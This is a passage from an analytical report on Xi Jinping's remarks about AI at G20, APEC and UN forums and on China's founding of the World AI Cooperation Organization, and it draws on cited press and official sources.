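On 17 October 2023, the day before Xi spoke, the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) interpreted the Initiative's opposition to barriers and "unilateral coercive measures" as a reference to those controls. But ministries don't write and clear an eleven-point document overnight. China had already opposed "exclusive groups" and "malicious obstruction" in its 2022 ethics paper, so the new controls made an existing complaint more topical.

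Two weeks after the forum, Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited China over objections from his own party, including from his predecessor Liz Truss, and Chatham House still thought on 30 October that Beijing might withdraw. China did send a delegation, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session. Concordia AI reported that he cited the Initiative, called for AI to remain under human control and asked for developing countries to have more say. According to Xinhua, the delegation promoted the Initiative at the summit and planned talks with individual countries.

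China, 27 other countries and the European Union also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which supports international research on the safety of the most advanced AI. China signed even though Britain was leading the process and chip controls had been tightened two weeks earlier, so its signature is better evidence of Beijing's views than most of the Initiative. But the declaration committed China only to dialogue and research, and did not limit its developers. Some Chinese scientists went further that autumn, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, who helped convene a meeting in England whose joint statement warned that future AI might escape human control altogether. The Initiative does not include that warning.

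### How China followed it up

Xi's diplomats took the Initiative to the United Nations first. Ambassador Zhang Jun, in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the secretary-general to circulate it to the General Assembly. He listed it under five agenda items, including the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Initiative never mentions. Somebody in the Chinese mission may have connected AI with biology, or the mission may only have wanted as many committees as possible to see the text.

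The Initiative's main result was a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, which the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously on 1 July 2024. It urges rich countries to narrow the gap with poorer ones, as Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, describes it as embodying the Initiative's core principles. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reported that the United States was a co-sponsor and that the resolution is not binding.

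The United States co-sponsored the resolution, which it would hardly have done if the text had attacked US export controls. The resolution puts the Initiative's complaint about barriers more politely, calling for "an open, fair and nondiscriminatory business environment" (quoted in Minlu Zhang, *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*, China Daily, 2024). It took up the part of the Initiative that treats AI as a useful technology most people lack access to, which almost everyone could accept.

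*Artificial Intelligence Issues*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists four later documents: a declaration from Shanghai in July 2024, a capacity-building plan in September 2024, a global governance action plan in July 2025 and an "AI+" cooperation initiative in September 2025. China had proposed discussing a UN institution, but in 2025 it offered to create an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. At home, the national standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), addressed mainly to companies. In July 2025 the BRICS leaders issued a statement devoted to AI governance, which stressed national sovereignty and the needs of the Global South.

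In November 2025, the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, still opened with the Initiative's original 2023 text. AI models had improved enormously in those two years, but Chinese diplomats could reuse the text because so little of it depends on what AI can do.

### Does it mainly protect China's access to technology?

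Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column in ChinaTalk, wrote that Beijing was using the Initiative to prioritize its own access to AI and its national sovereignty. He saw China as courting developing countries while fighting American chip restrictions. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected the emphasis on developing countries to bring China economic benefits and strengthen its leadership among them. ChinaTalk's editors pointed out that the Initiative's call for open-source AI was awkward because China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, the American website where developers share open models.

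China's wider AI policy supports this reading. MERICS found that Beijing was planning for self-reliance in AI, partly in response to the chip controls, while staying connected to global innovation networks where useful. A country in that position would write much the same provisions on open source and supply chains whether it expected AI to be a general-purpose technology like electricity or to surpass humans.

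Chinese officials reply that the benefits are meant for everyone. The Foreign Ministry called the Initiative a constructive approach to "universal concerns", and Fu Cong, Zhang Jun's successor at the United Nations, argued in 2024 that most people in developing countries had no real access to AI. *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (Jiang, 2025) cites China's support for the United Nations and open source, and its work with developing countries on computing power. China's self-interest doesn't make these claims untrue, and Chinese scholars sometimes acknowledge it openly. In a July 2026 report, Jiang and colleagues at Fudan University listed escaping developed countries' technological restrictions and monopoly on rules among the motives for BRICS cooperation on AI.

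The history of the safety provisions is a better answer to the critics. The committee wrote the human-control sentence for Chinese developers in September 2021, a year before Washington imposed its first sweeping chip controls, so it would be odd to call it a response to them. Huang also found real content in the proposals on testing, terrorism and human control, and thought they left room for cooperation with Western governments. He thought the change from "safety" to "security" in the official English might show a turn towards more practical concerns, but this is weak evidence because the Chinese word, 安全, had not changed.

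China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still complaining about access in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), protesting that others had deliberately cut supply chains. Xi also makes this complaint when he is not talking about AI. Earlier in his Belt and Road speech, he condemned sanctions, decoupling and supply-chain disruption in general, so the Initiative's complaint does not show how powerful a technology he thinks Washington is withholding.

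## Remarks at G20 summits, 2018–2024

The G20 brings together nineteen large economies, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union, and deals mainly with growth, trade and finance. Xi spoke at six of its summits between 2018 and 2024. He mentioned AI at three of them and objected to barriers, blocs or unequal treatment in technology at five.

| Summit | Form of text | Is AI named? | Closest wording |
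|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, 30 Nov 2018 | Speech in full | No | A new industrial revolution "will reshape human society in profound ways" |
| Osaka, 28 Jun 2019 | Speech in full | No | "new technologies, industries and forms of business" |
| Osaka, digital economy event, same day | State media report | Once | "the Internet, big data and artificial intelligence" |
| Riyadh, 21 Nov 2020 (by video) | Speech in full | Twice | "China supports increased dialogue on AI" |
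| Rome, 30 Oct 2021 (by video) | Speech in full | No | Digital economy "an important frontier" of innovation |
| Bali, 15 Nov 2022 | Speech in full | No | A fair environment for the digital economy |
| Bali, digital transformation session, 16 Nov 2022 | Readout | No | Closing the digital divide |
| Rio de Janeiro, session on hunger, 18 Nov 2024 | Speech in full | No | "digital, smart and green development" |
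| Rio de Janeiro, session on global governance, same day | Speech in full | Four sentences | "not a game of the rich countries and the wealthy" |

Premier Li Qiang attended the New Delhi summit in 2023 and the Johannesburg summit in 2025 in Xi's place. In Johannesburg, Li called for the widespread application and effective governance of AI, according to RTHK's *Premier makes AI appeal at G20 summit* (2025). Xi may soon add to the record. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reports that President Trump said on 5 December 2026 that Xi would attend the Florida summit on 14 and 15 December.

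### Buenos Aires and Osaka

The absence of AI from a G20 speech can mean very little. *Look Beyond the Horizon and Steer the World Economy* (Xi, 2018), delivered in Buenos Aires, does not mention AI, although Xi had chaired a Politburo study session devoted to it a month earlier. In the declaration adopted at the same summit, he and the other leaders promised further work on "artificial intelligence, emerging technologies and new business platforms" (text online at the G20 Research Group, University of Toronto).

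Xi talked instead about a new industrial revolution. He proposed that the G20 make it a priority to study the use and effects of new technologies, and he asked for better laws, education and job training to deal with the risks. He said this revolution will (将) deeply reshape human society, which is a bolder forecast than the one he made for AI in the letter to Shanghai that September.

In his 2019 Osaka speech, *Working Together to Build a High-Quality World Economy*, Xi urged countries to "rise above geographic and man-made fences" in innovation. Six weeks earlier, Washington had put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its export blacklist. Xi named AI only at a side event on the digital economy, and the only source for those remarks is a report by China's state broadcaster, CGTN's *Xi* (2019). He wanted the internet, big data and AI, the same three technologies he had listed in his 2018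 letter to Chongqing, to become part of the "real economy", the Chinese term for industry and services as opposed to finance. He also said that governments should properly handle the relationship between technology and employment, but he was speaking of new technologies in general.

### The offer in Riyadh

Saudi Arabia hosted the 2020 summit by video because of the pandemic, and Xi spoke from Beijing. In *Together, Let Us Fight COVID-19 and Create a Better Future* (Xi, 2020), he named AI twice, first when he said that COVID-19 had fuelled a boom in 5G, AI and smart cities and had sped up online shopping, online education and telemedicine. AI was one of several things he listed that had kept economies running while people stayed at home. He then mentioned problems with jobs, taxation and vulnerable groups, but attributed them to the digital economy as a whole.

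In the second half of the speech, on the world after the pandemic, Xi acknowledged other countries' concerns about data security, the digital divide, privacy and ethics. He then said that China supported more dialogue on AI and proposed a meeting on it "in due course", to advance the G20 AI Principles and guide AI's "healthy development". He gave no date or place, and his next sentence was about central bank digital currencies. The Chinese for "in due course", 适时, literally means "at an appropriate time". The Chinese wording on the principles is a little firmer than the English, since 推动落实 means to push for their implementation. "Healthy development" (健康发展) is a stock expression that Xi also used for the digital economy a few sentences earlier, where the translators chose "sound".

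Japan's presidency introduced the principles in 2019 as a non-binding text drawn from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to Turobov (2025) in *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, a University of Cambridge analysis of 71 G20 documents. Most OECD members are rich countries, and China is not a member. So in 2020 Xi was offering to promote principles that began among rich countries, and he did not suggest that those countries might keep AI to themselves.

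Xi's offer of an AI meeting gave no date and may have been only politeness. In the same speech, he used the same phrase, 适时召开 ("convene at an appropriate time"), to propose an international conference on food loss and waste. China did hold that conference, since by 2024 he was promising to go on hosting it. He did not mention the AI meeting again at the Rome or Bali summits. The closest equivalent was the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance in Shanghai in July 2024, which China held as its own event alongside the World AI Conference. Between 2020 and 2022, AI was apparently a lower priority than food in China's summit diplomacy. This is consistent with Xi expecting AI to be useful but to develop gradually, and equally consistent with the leadership being preoccupied with the pandemic.

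### Rome and Bali

Xi did not mention AI in his Rome speech the following year. In *Acting in Solidarity for a Shared Future*, Xi (2021) called innovation a decisive factor in development and said that exclusive blocs and ideological lines would only harm science. The eight fields he listed for his new Global Development Initiative included food security and the digital economy, but not AI. The government's advisers had published their norms on human control of AI only the month before, so the subject was under discussion in Beijing. Xi's drafters evidently didn't think it needed a line at the G20.

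Xi's apparent silence on AI at Bali is harder to explain, because one session there was entirely about digital transformation. He talked about digital skills, connectivity and a "digital Silk Road", but Xinhua's English readout, *China to continue working with G20 members on global digital economic paradigm* (2022), does not mention AI, and neither does its Chinese readout. He did attack "a small yard with high fences", which he said hurt others without benefiting the builder. The Biden administration had used this phrase for its policy of strictly controlling a narrow set of technologies, and it had imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips the month before. Those controls were aimed largely at AI, so Xi had an obvious reason to name it, but he spoke only of "science and technology".

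OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the Bali summit. Because Xi then missed New Delhi, two years passed before he next addressed the G20.

### Rio de Janeiro, 18 November 2024

Xi gave two speeches on the first day in Rio. The first, *Building a Just World of Common Development* (Xi, 2024), was about hunger and poverty. He asked for fewer "small yard, high fences" and set out eight actions for developing countries, including 360 billion yuan of support for Africa over three years and an open-science initiative with Brazil, South Africa and the African Union.

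Xi raised AI in the later speech, *Working Together for a Fair and Equitable Global Governance System* (Xi, 2024), under the fourth of its five points, on digital governance. After asking for the G20's digital ministers to play a leading role in making rules for new fields, he called for more international governance and cooperation on AI, which he wanted to be "for good and for all" and "not a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". The other three sentences on AI are about China's diplomacy. China had hosted the 2024 World AI Conference and issued the Shanghai Declaration, had worked with others for the UN resolution on AI capacity-building, and would hold another conference in 2025, to which he invited the G20's members.

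In Chinese, Xi's warning is about the future, saying that countries should *avoid* (避免) letting AI become such a game. The Chinese text also puts 富国和富人的游戏 ("a game of rich countries and rich people") in quotation marks, which the English leaves out. The marks don't necessarily mean that Xi was quoting anyone, since Chinese writers often put them around figures of speech, and the speech does the same with "safe haven" and "stabiliser". The more agreeable half of the sentence was not unique to Xi. Turobov found a pledge to "leverage AI for good and for all" in the documents of Brazil's G20 presidency, so Xi's addition was the rich countries' game.

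Xi offered the Shanghai Declaration, issued in July 2024, as evidence of China's good faith. Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), the English text, covers development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life. It describes AI's challenges as "unprecedented", especially in safety and ethics, and repeats much of the Global AI Governance Initiative on testing by risk level, terrorism and the role of the United Nations. It calls for a "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" and no technical barriers. It also promises to monitor and soften AI's impact on jobs and to improve "AI-enabled human work", which assumes that people will keep working, with AI to help them. The Initiative demanded that AI always remain under human control, but the declaration has a milder clause on using AI to prevent AI risks, "on the basis of human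 decision-making and supervision". The text uses "we agree" and "we decide" throughout but lists no signatories, so its promises are not attributed to anyone in particular.

### What the Rio line assumes about AI

When Xi said that AI should not be a game of the rich countries and the wealthy, he assumed that AI will bring large gains and that a few countries and people could keep most of them. This fits a view of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which lit most homes in rich countries decades before it did in poor ones, a delay that did poor countries great harm. It also fits a belief in AGI. If machines could do most intellectual work, their owners would need far less foreign labour, and poor countries could lose their usual way of catching up. Xi did not say how large the gains would be or what would produce them, so the remark does not show which of these he expects.

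Xi attached no sum to AI on the day he cited 360 billion yuan for Africa. The plan China had announced at the United Nations that September included ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. That would be a reasonable start on spreading a useful tool, but a very weak response to a permanent monopoly on machine intelligence. The small offer doesn't rule out that Xi expects AGI, since governments often offer little for problems they believe to be grave, and if he did expect AGI he would have more reason to spend the money at home.

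In Rio, Xi also presented concentrated ownership of AI as the danger. Governments that fear a technology usually try to limit who has it, as the nuclear powers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his remark suggests that he did not see AI mainly as a weapon. This is weak evidence, though, because a warning against the spread of AI would have displeased the countries he was courting.

Xi's remarks on vaccines are a closer parallel. In Riyadh he wanted COVID-19 vaccines to become a global public good that people everywhere could get and afford, and in Rome he supported waiving patents and transferring more technology to developing countries. In 2025 he told the Chongqing expo that AI should be an "international public good". He seems to have applied to AI the language he had used for a scarce and valuable medicine, which suggests that he was thinking mainly about distribution.

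"The wealthy" is an odd addition to the phrase because it extends the criticism from rich states to rich people, presumably including the owners of technology companies. Turobov notes that the G20's documents leave ownership, profits and market power in AI largely unexamined, so Xi was raising a subject the group had mostly avoided. He proposed nothing to address it, and China has technology billionaires of its own. He may have included "the wealthy" mainly because 富国 (rich countries) and 富人 (rich people) sound good together in Chinese.

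### Speaking for the Global South

A rival explanation is that Xi's line about AI not being a "game of rich countries" has little to do with AI's abilities, and that he was claiming to speak for developing countries against American export controls. The setting supports this explanation, since President Lula of Brazil had put hunger and poverty at the top of the agenda and Donald Trump had won the US election two weeks earlier. Ma (2024), in *Xi Jinping Positions China as a Reliable Partner for the Global South*, read the two speeches together as an attempt to present China as the calm and stable power. Mobile World Live, a trade publication, said Xi appeared to attack US trade policy on cutting-edge technology. BusinessWorld's *China's Xi says AI should not be a 'game of rich countries'* reported the line alongside his pledges of aid.

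Xi's foreign minister had been blunter two months earlier. Wang Yi (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, told a UN meeting that countries should not "erect walls, decouple or discriminate", and that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony. Xi's softer wording suited a meeting that the American president was attending. It also depended on a claim from his earlier speech that day, that China "will always be a member of the Global South". Without that claim, China, with the world's second-largest economy and some of its best AI models, would look like one of the players in the game.

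Export controls alone do not explain Xi's line on AI, however. He attacked the "small yard" in the other speech, which did not mention AI. Two sentences after the line on AI, he took credit for a UN resolution that the United States had backed (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). He had also told the Bali summit that the world could not be stable while the rich grew richer and the poor were made poorer (Xi, 2022, *Working Together to Meet the Challenges of Our Times*), and in Rio he reminded the leaders of this a few hours before he applied the same idea to AI. He linked the gap between rich and poor to security policy much more directly in July 2026, when, according to The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, he warned of "new historical injustices".

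G20 conventions also explain some of what is missing from Xi's remarks. Turobov found that G20 documents never use the language of competition, race or rivalry when discussing AI. A leader who privately saw a race to AGI would have broken with nine years of practice by mentioning it there.

Officials soon treated the Rio phrase as a stock phrase. *AI development cannot be a game of rich countries* (2024), an editorial in the Party-owned Global Times, took it up three days later. By March 2025 a Chinese spokesperson was applying it to scientific and technological innovation as a whole, not just AI, according to Xinhua's *China prevents sci-tech innovation from becoming game of rich nations* (2025).

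## APEC 2025 and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Two days before he spoke in Rio, Xi was in Lima for the 2024 summit of APEC, whose 21 members include China and the United States. APEC deals with trade and growth, and in his speeches there Xi presents AI as a source of growth. He also meets the American president at the summits, and in those meetings he has discussed AI's dangers.

### San Francisco 2023 and Lima 2024

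In San Francisco in November 2023, Xi told the APEC leaders that the region should support the use of new technologies, including AI, big data, cloud computing and quantum computing. In Lima he asked for closer cooperation in AI, quantum information and health science, in an environment free of discrimination. The phrase about discrimination is his usual way of objecting to American export controls. Both times he mentioned AI only briefly and did not say what he thought it could do.

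Xi went further in his talks with President Biden. They met outside San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva the following May. In Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way, wording also used in the Global AI Governance Initiative. They signed no agreement, but both governments included the statement on nuclear weapons in their readouts.

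This commitment is one of the few limits on China's own conduct that Xi has accepted in connection with AI, and he had reasons to refuse it. China says little about its nuclear forces. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan, and American officials had been publicly urging it to make this commitment. Because Xi agreed to something a rival had asked for, the statement deserves more weight than a list of technologies in a speech.

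Xi's promise of human control is less clear evidence of the capabilities he expects, because a machine doesn't need to be very intelligent to launch missiles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a largely automatic system, Perimeter, to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed its leaders. Xi may have insisted on human control because he thinks AI is unreliable, or because he expects it to become so fast that generals will be tempted to rely on it. He was also unlikely to hand the decision to software anyway, because the Party has never wanted anyone else to control the armed forces. The wording leaves open how far AI may help with early warning or advice, either of which could influence a human decision.

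### From the premier's proposal to Xi's

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the opening of that year's World AI Conference (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that the government provisionally planned to put the headquarters in Shanghai. According to Reuters, Li warned in the same speech that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi had given a similar warning in Rio eight months earlier, but had named "the wealthy" instead of companies.

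Xi took up the proposal at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. The speech probably doesn't mark a change of mind, since a premier would hardly have announced a new international body without Xi's approval. But it showed foreign governments that China's top leader backed the project. Later official accounts give him the leading role. In June 2026, the government reported that it was speeding up preparations. The news item, which Fudan University reposted as *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), goes directly from that announcement to Xi's speech in Gyeongju.

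### What Xi said in Gyeongju

Xi had met President Trump in Busan two days before the leaders' session, which Trump did not stay to attend. The Chinese readout of their meeting listed AI as an area for cooperation, along with telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease.

On 31 October Xi addressed the region's business leaders in writing. In *Putting the Asia Pacific at the Forefront of the Joint Endeavor* (Xi, 2025), he mentioned AI once, as the first of five fields in which he said China was making breakthroughs, followed by quantum technologies, humanoid robots, new-energy vehicles and biomedicine. He was trying to attract investors, and the sentence is more about China's strength in technology than about AI.

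In the English text of *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), his speech to the leaders the next day, Xi says that the rapid advance of frontier technologies such as AI "is opening new horizons for humanity". The Chinese is flatter. One long sentence covers the whole "new round" of technological revolution and industrial transformation, mentions AI's rapid progress as a notable part of it, and says that it has opened up new prospects (新前景) for human society. The translators split the sentence in two, which gives AI a larger part than it has in the original.

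The English version differs in a similar way a few paragraphs later. It has "AI is very important for shaping the future", while the Chinese says that AI has great significance for future development (未来发展). In Party language, "development" usually means economic and social progress, so the English makes Xi sound more impressed by AI than the Chinese does.

The Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting* (2025), leaves out both points. It describes the technological revolution, rather than AI, as opening new horizons, and it omits the sentence about the future. The officials who shortened the speech evidently saw Xi's general remarks on AI as dispensable, but they kept the practical part, including the proposed organisation, "AI literacy" and narrowing the gap between countries.

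In his Gyeongju speech, Xi said he wanted AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. The Politburo readout of April 2025 applies the same three adjectives (有益、安全、公平) to China's own AI, so he was using a domestic formula abroad. The speech omits "controllable", which he had used in Johannesburg in 2023. He probably left it out because his audience was interested in growth, not because he had stopped worrying about control, since he returned to the older formula in July 2026.

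Xi asked APEC's members to deepen cooperation on open-source technologies and to build an open, competitive "ecosystem" for innovation. He was speaking of technology in general, just before the passage on AI. Chinese companies had caught up a good deal since the Initiative recommended open-source AI in 2023, and by late 2025 companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were publishing some of the best open models in the world. Xi was therefore encouraging them to give away systems that China had paid to develop, which is evidence against the view that he expected the next few models to be dangerous in the wrong hands. The evidence is not decisive, because free models also win users and influence, and Chinese companies still trailed the best American ones.

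Xi then said he hoped that the new organisation would supply "public goods on AI". This is narrower than the "international public good" in his letter to Chongqing, and more realistic, because an organisation can supply shared standards, courses or data without anyone giving up a commercial product. The only use of AI he described was in health care, where he promised to help carry out an APEC initiative.

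Xi named no risk from AI. The challenges he listed were slow growth, the gap between rich and poor countries, climate change, and food and energy security.

### What APEC's leaders agreed

The leaders' joint declaration covers AI's effect on jobs, which depends on AI's abilities. According to the summary in APEC (2025), *APEC Leaders Issue Gyeongju Declaration*, the leaders recognised that AI and demographic change "are reshaping labor markets", with profound and long-term implications. In Gyeongju, Xi did not mention AI's effect on jobs, although he had included employment in his letter to Shanghai seven years before. He talked about ageing only in a separate passage on China's population services and the "silver economy" of goods for older people.

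South Korea, as host, was probably responsible for the pairing, since it has one of the lowest birth rates in the world and so has its own reasons to ask whether machines can replace missing workers. Still, Xi joined a declaration that treats AI as already changing the demand for labour. This commits him to little, because the declaration contains only what none of the 21 members objected to.

The leaders also endorsed an APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030, which aims to advance a "successful AI transformation" and build AI capacities "at all levels". It therefore overlaps with the training and literacy that Xi was offering. The United States, an APEC member, accepted this agenda. APEC's summary does not mention China's proposed organisation. *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change* (Hairsine, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, gives it one sentence.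 Xi was able to present the idea at the summit, but the group did not visibly endorse it.

### How the organisation came into being

For almost a year no country formally announced that it would join, and then 29 signed the treaty on one day, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

| Date | Event | Countries signed up |
|---|---|---|
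| 26 Jul 2025 | Li Qiang proposes the organisation in Shanghai | None |
| 1 Nov 2025 | Xi presents it to APEC's leaders in Gyeongju | None announced |
| 16 Jul 2026 | Governments sign the founding agreement in Shanghai | 29 |
| 17 Jul 2026 | Xi announces the founding at the World AI Conference | 29 |
| 30–31 Jul 2026 | Eight more countries sign | 37 |
| By 19 Aug 2026 | Press reports give a new total | 38 |
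| 6 Nov 2026 | China's legislature ratifies the agreement | 38 |

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists representatives of Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other signatories, and reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The Next Web also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

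None of the countries named in these reports belongs to the G7, the group of large rich democracies. At least five of APEC's 21 members joined (China, Russia, Indonesia, Brunei and Vietnam), but South Korea, where Xi had made his appeal, has joined an American-led group instead. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official delegates to the conference, so most of the governments that came did not sign.

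Xi told the conference that the organisation had come into being, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling it "an important milestone in the history of AI development". A Chinese-language report that Xinhua published two days later more cautiously calls the signing an important interim step. It says the agreement lays the legal basis for the organisation's formal establishment, so the members still had to get it running.

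The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a decision Xinhua published that evening. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify, which means that none of the other 37 signatories had done so. According to Xinhua, he promised to push ahead with turning the organisation into a working body (实体化运行), but he gave no opening date and named nobody to run it. An *Economic Daily* commentary, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), presented the ratification, less than four months after the signing, as proof of China's sincerity, and criticised the severe under-representation of developing countries in AI governance. At the end of 2026 the organisation has a treaty, a city and 38 signatories, but it is not yet clear what it will do.

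### Does its mandate cover highly capable AI?

The agreement makes the organisation an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", the phrase Xi had used in Gyeongju. According to Xinhua's report of 19 July, the agreement also sets out the body's principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership rules.

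The same report gives three priorities for the organisation. The most important is capacity-building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research, so that developing countries get access to AI and an equal share of the benefits. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members run their own versions of China's "AI+" campaign, and encourage joint work on open source. The third is to support the United Nations, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

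Six members of RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, are among the founders. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) gives a more technical list of main functions: harmonising technical standards, making systems from different countries work together, and supporting open source. The aims include "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, but RCC lists no function that would secure it.

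These official descriptions do not deal specifically with highly capable AI. They do not mention testing of the most advanced models, thresholds beyond which developers must stop, reporting of accidents, or loss of control. An organisation meant to contain a dangerous technology would need at least some of these, and probably inspectors as well, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear material. Chinese officials instead promise, according to Xinhua, that membership will not place "unnecessary" (不必要) constraints or limits on any country's AI development. That wording leaves a little room for necessary limits, but nobody has suggested what they might be.

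Xinhua nevertheless opens its English report on the founding by saying that the organisation will cope with opportunities and challenges posed by "thinking machines". The phrase comes from Xi's speech the same day, but the functions officials describe would apply to translation software or crop forecasting as much as to thinking machines.

The World AI Cooperation Organization would suit Xi if he expected AI to spread like electricity, since it would train people, agree on technical standards and help Chinese suppliers find customers. The same design could also suit a leader who expected far more powerful AI. Governments in poor countries are unlikely to sign up for restrictions on systems they don't have, and China would be reluctant to let 37 other countries vote on the work of its best laboratories. A Chinese leader worried about superintelligence would want to discuss it with Washington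 first.

Some evidence suggests that China keeps the two subjects apart. *Шанхайская симфония* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported in July that China and the United States planned high-level consultations for September, separate from the new organisation, on common approaches to the safety of the most advanced models. The nuclear statement in Lima also came out of a private meeting, on the same trip on which Xi talked to larger audiences about growth and fairness. The absence of highly capable AI from the organisation's mandate is therefore good evidence of what China wants from developing countries, but much weaker evidence of how powerful Xi expects AI to become.

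### The American objection

The United States had already rejected global AI governance in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The Next Web reported that at a UN dialogue the week before the Shanghai signing, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good.

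The argument about regulation hardly applies to an organisation that promises not to constrain its members. Washington's actions suggest it was more concerned about which countries would supply and support each other. A Reuters report, republished as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of a June 2026 American statement on AI. The draft warned them that the United States would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined China's. The American coalition, Pax Silica, began in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. According to the report, American officials hoped to deprive China of resources in a race to build the most sophisticated AI.

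The letter argued that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Kazakhstan, a potential source of critical minerals, was the only country then known to have joined both sides. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, had praised the new organisation in Shanghai.

China replied that it was not asking anyone to choose. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said each country has the right to pick its partners according to its own conditions and needs. In the Global Times, Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (2026) quoted Chinese observers who called the American plan a zero-sum gamble. The founding agreement is consistent with China's reply, since Xinhua reports that members remain free to cooperate with anyone else. The position also suited China, which would gain more than the United States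 from countries that belonged to both groups.

Stanciuc traces the organisation to a doctrine of "digital sovereignty", the claim that every country may choose its own path in digital technology. China set out the doctrine in a paper to the United Nations a week after the signing. Countries can easily accept membership on these terms, but the organisation would struggle to restrain a member building something dangerous.

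### Doubts about a Chinese-led body

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes the organisation as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. That description is awkward for China, which says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. China responds that the agreement follows the UN Charter and that the organisation will explore cooperation with the UN. Guterres supported China's case by calling the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, but he also said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and most nations have not yet joined.

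Specialists in DigiChina's July 2026 forum raised more practical doubts. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw the organisation as a way to compete with Washington over governance and to steer developing countries towards Chinese AI. She said China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies had not been particularly successful, but she thought this offer was more attractive than most, because many developing countries can't afford the best American models and resent following rules that others wrote. She wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before concluding that the organisation was gaining support. Nine more countries joined over the next month, but judging by the eight that Fudan University names, they did not make the membership much broader.

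Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, doubted that China would put its promises of equality and diversity ahead of its own political preferences. She thought Beijing would be unlikely to help Taiwan, for example, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages. She also thought China's claim to belong to the developing world was getting harder to sustain. She still expected the offer to carry weight in the majority of countries, which have no leading AI laboratories.

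An Asian diplomat quoted by Reuters similarly said that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by offering help with AI skills, and that it portrays itself as the voice of countries "being left behind in the AI race". Vietnam and Brunei signed two weeks later.

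## The speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026

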